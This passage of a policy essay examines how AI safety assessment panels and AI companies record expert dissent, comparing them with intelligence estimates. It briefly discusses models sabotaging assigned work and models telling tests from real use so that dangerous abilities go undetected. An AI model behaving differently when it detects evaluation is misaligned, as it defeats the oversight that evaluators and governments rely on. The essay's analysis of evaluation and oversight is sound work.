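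Walter Bedell Smith made almost the same arrangement for American estimates in 1950, except that he gave the right to add a footnote to agencies rather than individuals. In the AI assessment, only members of the advisory panel have that right. A scientist who helped write a chapter and lost the argument over its conclusion doesn't have it, and neither did Samuel Adams at the CIA.

One of the 32 panel members, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, used the procedure for recording disagreement in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). He thought the report's tone "excessively negative". He feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would take less notice of the report as a result. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and assessments of its effect on human rights.

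Seoighe's objections appear with his name and country, but on page 86, after the conclusion. He disputed the tone and coverage rather than any finding. The contributors wrote in the conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", so one named objector was a poor measure of their disagreement. They repeated this in the 2025 edition, as quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. According to the UK government (2025), that edition followed the agreed procedures.

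The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists no section for differing views. It describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only", and the writers used that feedback where they thought it appropriate. The 2024 rules applied only to the first report, and the organisers were supposed to review them before the next, so the right to a footnote may have lapsed.

The 2026 summary does include some disagreement. It reports that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages significantly. It does not name the economists or say how many hold each view. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor.

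### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for a yearly report that is relevant to policy without prescribing it and that excludes military uses of AI. The terms include detailed rules on nationality and conflicts of interest, but none on consensus, voting or dissent.

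Three months earlier, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had already proposed including notes of dissenting opinions. It also proposed that an advisory council approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

In practice the panel seems to have chosen something close to consensus drafting. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that when the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, its co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters that a finding needed broad scientific consensus to be included. She called this approach cautious. It guards against false alarms, but if a third of the members saw a serious danger and the rest did not, governments might never hear of it.

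The preliminary report acknowledges that "no member endorses every point". This would be true whether each of the 40 members objected to a different minor detail or 15 of them rejected the main conclusion. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements and did not explain how it settles the text when members disagree. They also write that the panel's mandate is explicitly to document disagreement as well as consensus. The founding resolution contains no such instruction, but their criticism does not depend on this claim.

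### The scientific panel under the EU AI Act

The European panel has more power than the others because it helps to enforce a law. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can send the office a "qualified alert" when they suspect a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model or place extra duties on the company, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

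The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets different thresholds for different steps:

| Step | Members needed, out of 60 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with interested parties | 3 | The chair may have one organised, and its conclusions are public |
| Ask for a developer's documents | 20 | The AI Office may refuse |
| Send a qualified alert | 31 | The AI Office acts on the alert or closes it |

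A minority can therefore seek evidence but cannot send an alert. If 30 members believe a model is dangerous and 30 do not, the panel sends nothing, and the regulation has no provision for the 30 to record their reasons. It also does not specify whether an alert that passes by 31 votes to 29 must mention the objections.

The panel could fill this gap in its rules of procedure, which it writes itself and which must be public. Those rules must also cover voting by "silence procedure", under which people who do not respond count as agreeing. The members of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee approved the final draft of the 2002 Iraq dossier this way.

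The rules and published texts of the three bodies compare as follows:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the text? | The chair | Not specified; in practice, broad consensus | A majority for alerts; otherwise the panel's own rules |
| Who may record a dissent? | Advisory panel members, under the 2024 rules | No provision in the resolution | No provision in the regulation |
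| Are dissenters named? | One in 2024; no such section in 2026 | No provision | No provision |
| What do readers learn of disagreement? | In the 2026 summary, opposing views without names | That no member endorses every point | No requirement to tell them |

### Who can object inside the companies

When a company assesses its own model, no other agency takes part. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigned a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff to review test results and safeguards. The company's leaders could accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversaw their decisions. Any employee could raise a concern about how the company was applying the framework. The group's papers are internal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders receive both views when the group is divided.

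Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. If they approved the release, they first had to send the board the assessment and any internal and outside feedback, so a critic's comments could reach people above the decision-makers. Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously, but a risk estimate that an employee thinks is too low is not necessarily a breach. Both companies have changed their rules over time, and a promise to circulate feedback does not show how often anyone gives it.

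Outside assessors depend on the companies they assess for access. METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, because METR had seen confidential information. A company has a fair claim to protect trade secrets, but readers cannot tell whether such a review removed a secret or a criticism unless the assessor is free to tell them.

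METR's disagreement with Anthropic in October 2025 was more visible. Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its models might sabotage the work people gave them, along with reviews by METR and an internal team. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR accepted the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. Disagreements about the argument matter even when reviewers accept the conclusion, as the Energy Department's vote on Iraq's nuclear programme showed.

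OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, published reports on the same day about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Simultaneous publication lets people compare accounts before one of them becomes the accepted version. OpenAI was reporting on its own systems, so it had the most direct access to the records and the strongest interest in the findings. METR and Redwood had less at stake, but outsiders investigating such an incident need the company's logs. Their agreement is real corroboration if they can choose which logs to see, but three matching conclusions based on logs the company selected are little better evidence than one.

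### Equal access to evidence

Brian Jones could not judge the British claims about Iraqi chemical weapons because his superiors would not show him the report behind them. Governments had collected that evidence and could have shared it, whereas most of the evidence about AI belongs to the company under assessment. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warned about developers testing their own systems but relied heavily on developers' results for its claims about what AI can do.

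The EU panel can ask for documents, but the regulation allows only the member in charge of the task and the appointed contributors, normally two, to see them. If the panel then votes on an alert, the other 57 members vote without having read the documents. Giving all 60 members access would risk leaks, but the three who have read the documents could be asked to give their colleagues a written account of what the documents establish and where the three disagree.

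Money can also discourage dissent. A consultant who offends an AI company may lose the next contract, whereas a State Department analyst does not lose a salary by offending Iran. The EU regulation bars panel members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. This removes the most obvious pressure but excludes many of the people who know the newest systems best. Even without payment, evaluators can still depend on AI companies for access. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to test their next models.

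The lesson therefore carries over but is harder to apply. Companies will not give every critic everything, so reviewers should at least state what they asked for and did not get.

### Balanced membership

The Rumsfeld Commission included people with opposed views, while Team B did not. The AI panels have elaborate rules on balance, but these cover members' backgrounds rather than their views. The UN panel may include no more than two people of one nationality or affiliation, and the Secretary-General had to consider gender and region in choosing its members. The EU panel has similar rules. The UN panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, but they may still hold much the same opinion about whether AI is dangerous.

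The writers and advisers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report are more varied in this sense. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that such fears are exaggerated. If all four accepted a finding, that would be good evidence for it. But readers cannot assume that they did, because the disclaimer says that no contributor necessarily holds the views in the text.

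The panels also share members. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report. He also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded. He may be the best person for both jobs, but a minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two independent opinions.

Financial ties make it harder to judge who is neutral. The United Nations describes the panel's members as independent of any government, company or institution. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such links would not prove that anyone changed a finding. In July, Tucker and colleagues had already made the narrower complaint that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network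 Fund) but did not give the amounts or publish its members' declarations of interest. The EU panel has to publish such declarations.

Excluding industry altogether also has a drawback, because companies can correct errors that nobody else would notice. Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies to submit evidence for the full report. By 2026 the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies are more useful as reviewers whose comments are public than as members with a vote.

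### Dissent carried into the summary

Bush's one-page summary of the 2002 Iraq estimate mentioned the dispute over the aluminium tubes, while Seoighe's note came 77 pages after the start of the executive summary. A named dissent need not take much space. In an invented example, a panel of 40 might write:

> AI will probably take over most routine office work by 2032. Eleven of the 40 members think this unlikely, mainly because firms are slow to reorganise.

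The second sentence gives a minister the size of the minority and its reasons for disagreeing, and suggests something to watch. "Experts disagree about the effects on employment" would leave all of this out.

Dissents about AI are harder to keep up to date because AI changes faster than the subjects of most intelligence estimates. A February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, which considered evidence published before December 2025, found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. If an expert had objected in 2025 that agents were useless for anything longer than ten minutes, the objection would have been right at the time but wrong by the next edition, and a reader in 2026 might take the old footnote for a current opinion.

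Panels could deal with this by naming the model and date an objection applies to, and asking the dissenter whether it also covers the model's successor. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, so a member who changes their mind in the autumn of 2026 may need a quicker way to record the change. The agencies that updated their positions on the origin of COVID-19 did not have to wait for a new joint estimate.

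### "Could" kept apart from "likely"

In 1998 Congress turned a finding that North Korea could build a long-range missile quickly into an argument that it soon would. Readers can make the same mistake with statements about AI. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "plausible" that progress by 2030 could slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. Every expert could agree with that sentence because it allows for almost any outcome. The same edition of their report also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which are more useful to someone who must choose whether to prepare for a slowdown or an acceleration.

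In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The possible harm was severe enough to justify precautions without proof that it was probable. But a reader who hears only that a company "could not rule out" the danger may think the company found it likely, when its tests may have been too weak to exclude it.

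Tests that find nothing are also harder to interpret when the thing tested can respond to the test. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the test never gives a false alarm. If the test would catch the ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If the model often recognises the test, so the test would catch the ability only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 15%.

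Two experts can draw very different conclusions when a test finds no problem, as the Army and the Air Force did when nobody could find Soviet missile sites. Each expert should state how often they think the test would detect a problem that exists, because further experiments can check that number.

### Scoring the claims later

A panel could keep the record that most intelligence agencies lack. The 2026 edition's forecasts of AI capabilities are suitable for this, because researchers can check whether a system passes a particular test by a particular date. Since models change quickly, assessors would also build a record faster than analysts who forecast the size of a missile force ten years ahead.

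The claims that matter most are much harder to score. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The chance of three years without one is 97% if the first expert is right and 73% if the second is. After three such years, a reader who began by thinking the two equally credible should give the first only a 57% chance of being right. After six months, by which time the company may have replaced the model, the figure is only 51%.

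Precautions also make it harder to judge whether a warning was right, because the warning may prevent the harm it predicts. Some claims about losing control of AI have no deadline, so the passage of time alone can't disprove them. A few releases without incident could also give an AI company false confidence, as the shuttle's early flights did for NASA's managers.

Assessors can instead score predictions about the steps on which the large claim depends. Someone who expects a catastrophe through cyberattacks presumably also expects AI systems to break into well-defended networks unaided by some date, and someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated should expect them to fail. A good record on such questions would be some reason, though not a strong one, to listen to an expert on the larger question, because a person may forecast technical progress accurately and still judge poorly how governments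 or criminals will use it.

### Visible dissent as an excuse

Opponents of recorded dissent could point to the press coverage of the interim report. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* led with the experts' disagreement rather than the harms they agreed on, such as scams and deepfakes. A government that does not want to regulate AI could quote such a headline and delay until experts agree. A campaigner could quote the most frightened member of a panel as though the rest agreed. American officials treated the FBI's minority view of a Venezuelan gang in much the same way in 2025.

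The danger is greater for AI than for most intelligence questions, because the panels publish their findings and the companies affected can pay people to publicise the convenient ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. People who favour acting early and people who favour waiting can both cite a dissent to support their case. Seoighe worried that a gloomy tone would weaken the report's influence, and a prominent list of disagreements might weaken it too.

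Politicians may be tempted to quote selectively from an agreed text too, and a panel would lose more credibility by being caught hiding a serious disagreement than by recording it in a footnote. Panels can make misuse harder by printing how many members hold each view and what probabilities they assign. Readers can then easily see when a politician has quoted one member out of 40.

Probabilities also show whether a disagreement matters to the decision, as the odds at Abbottabad did. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 1%. Experts who put the chance at 2% and 20% disagree by a factor of ten, but both estimates justify buying it, so their dispute does not give a government a reason to wait. If the lower estimate were 0.2%, the dispute would matter, and the government would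 have reason to ask what evidence could settle it.
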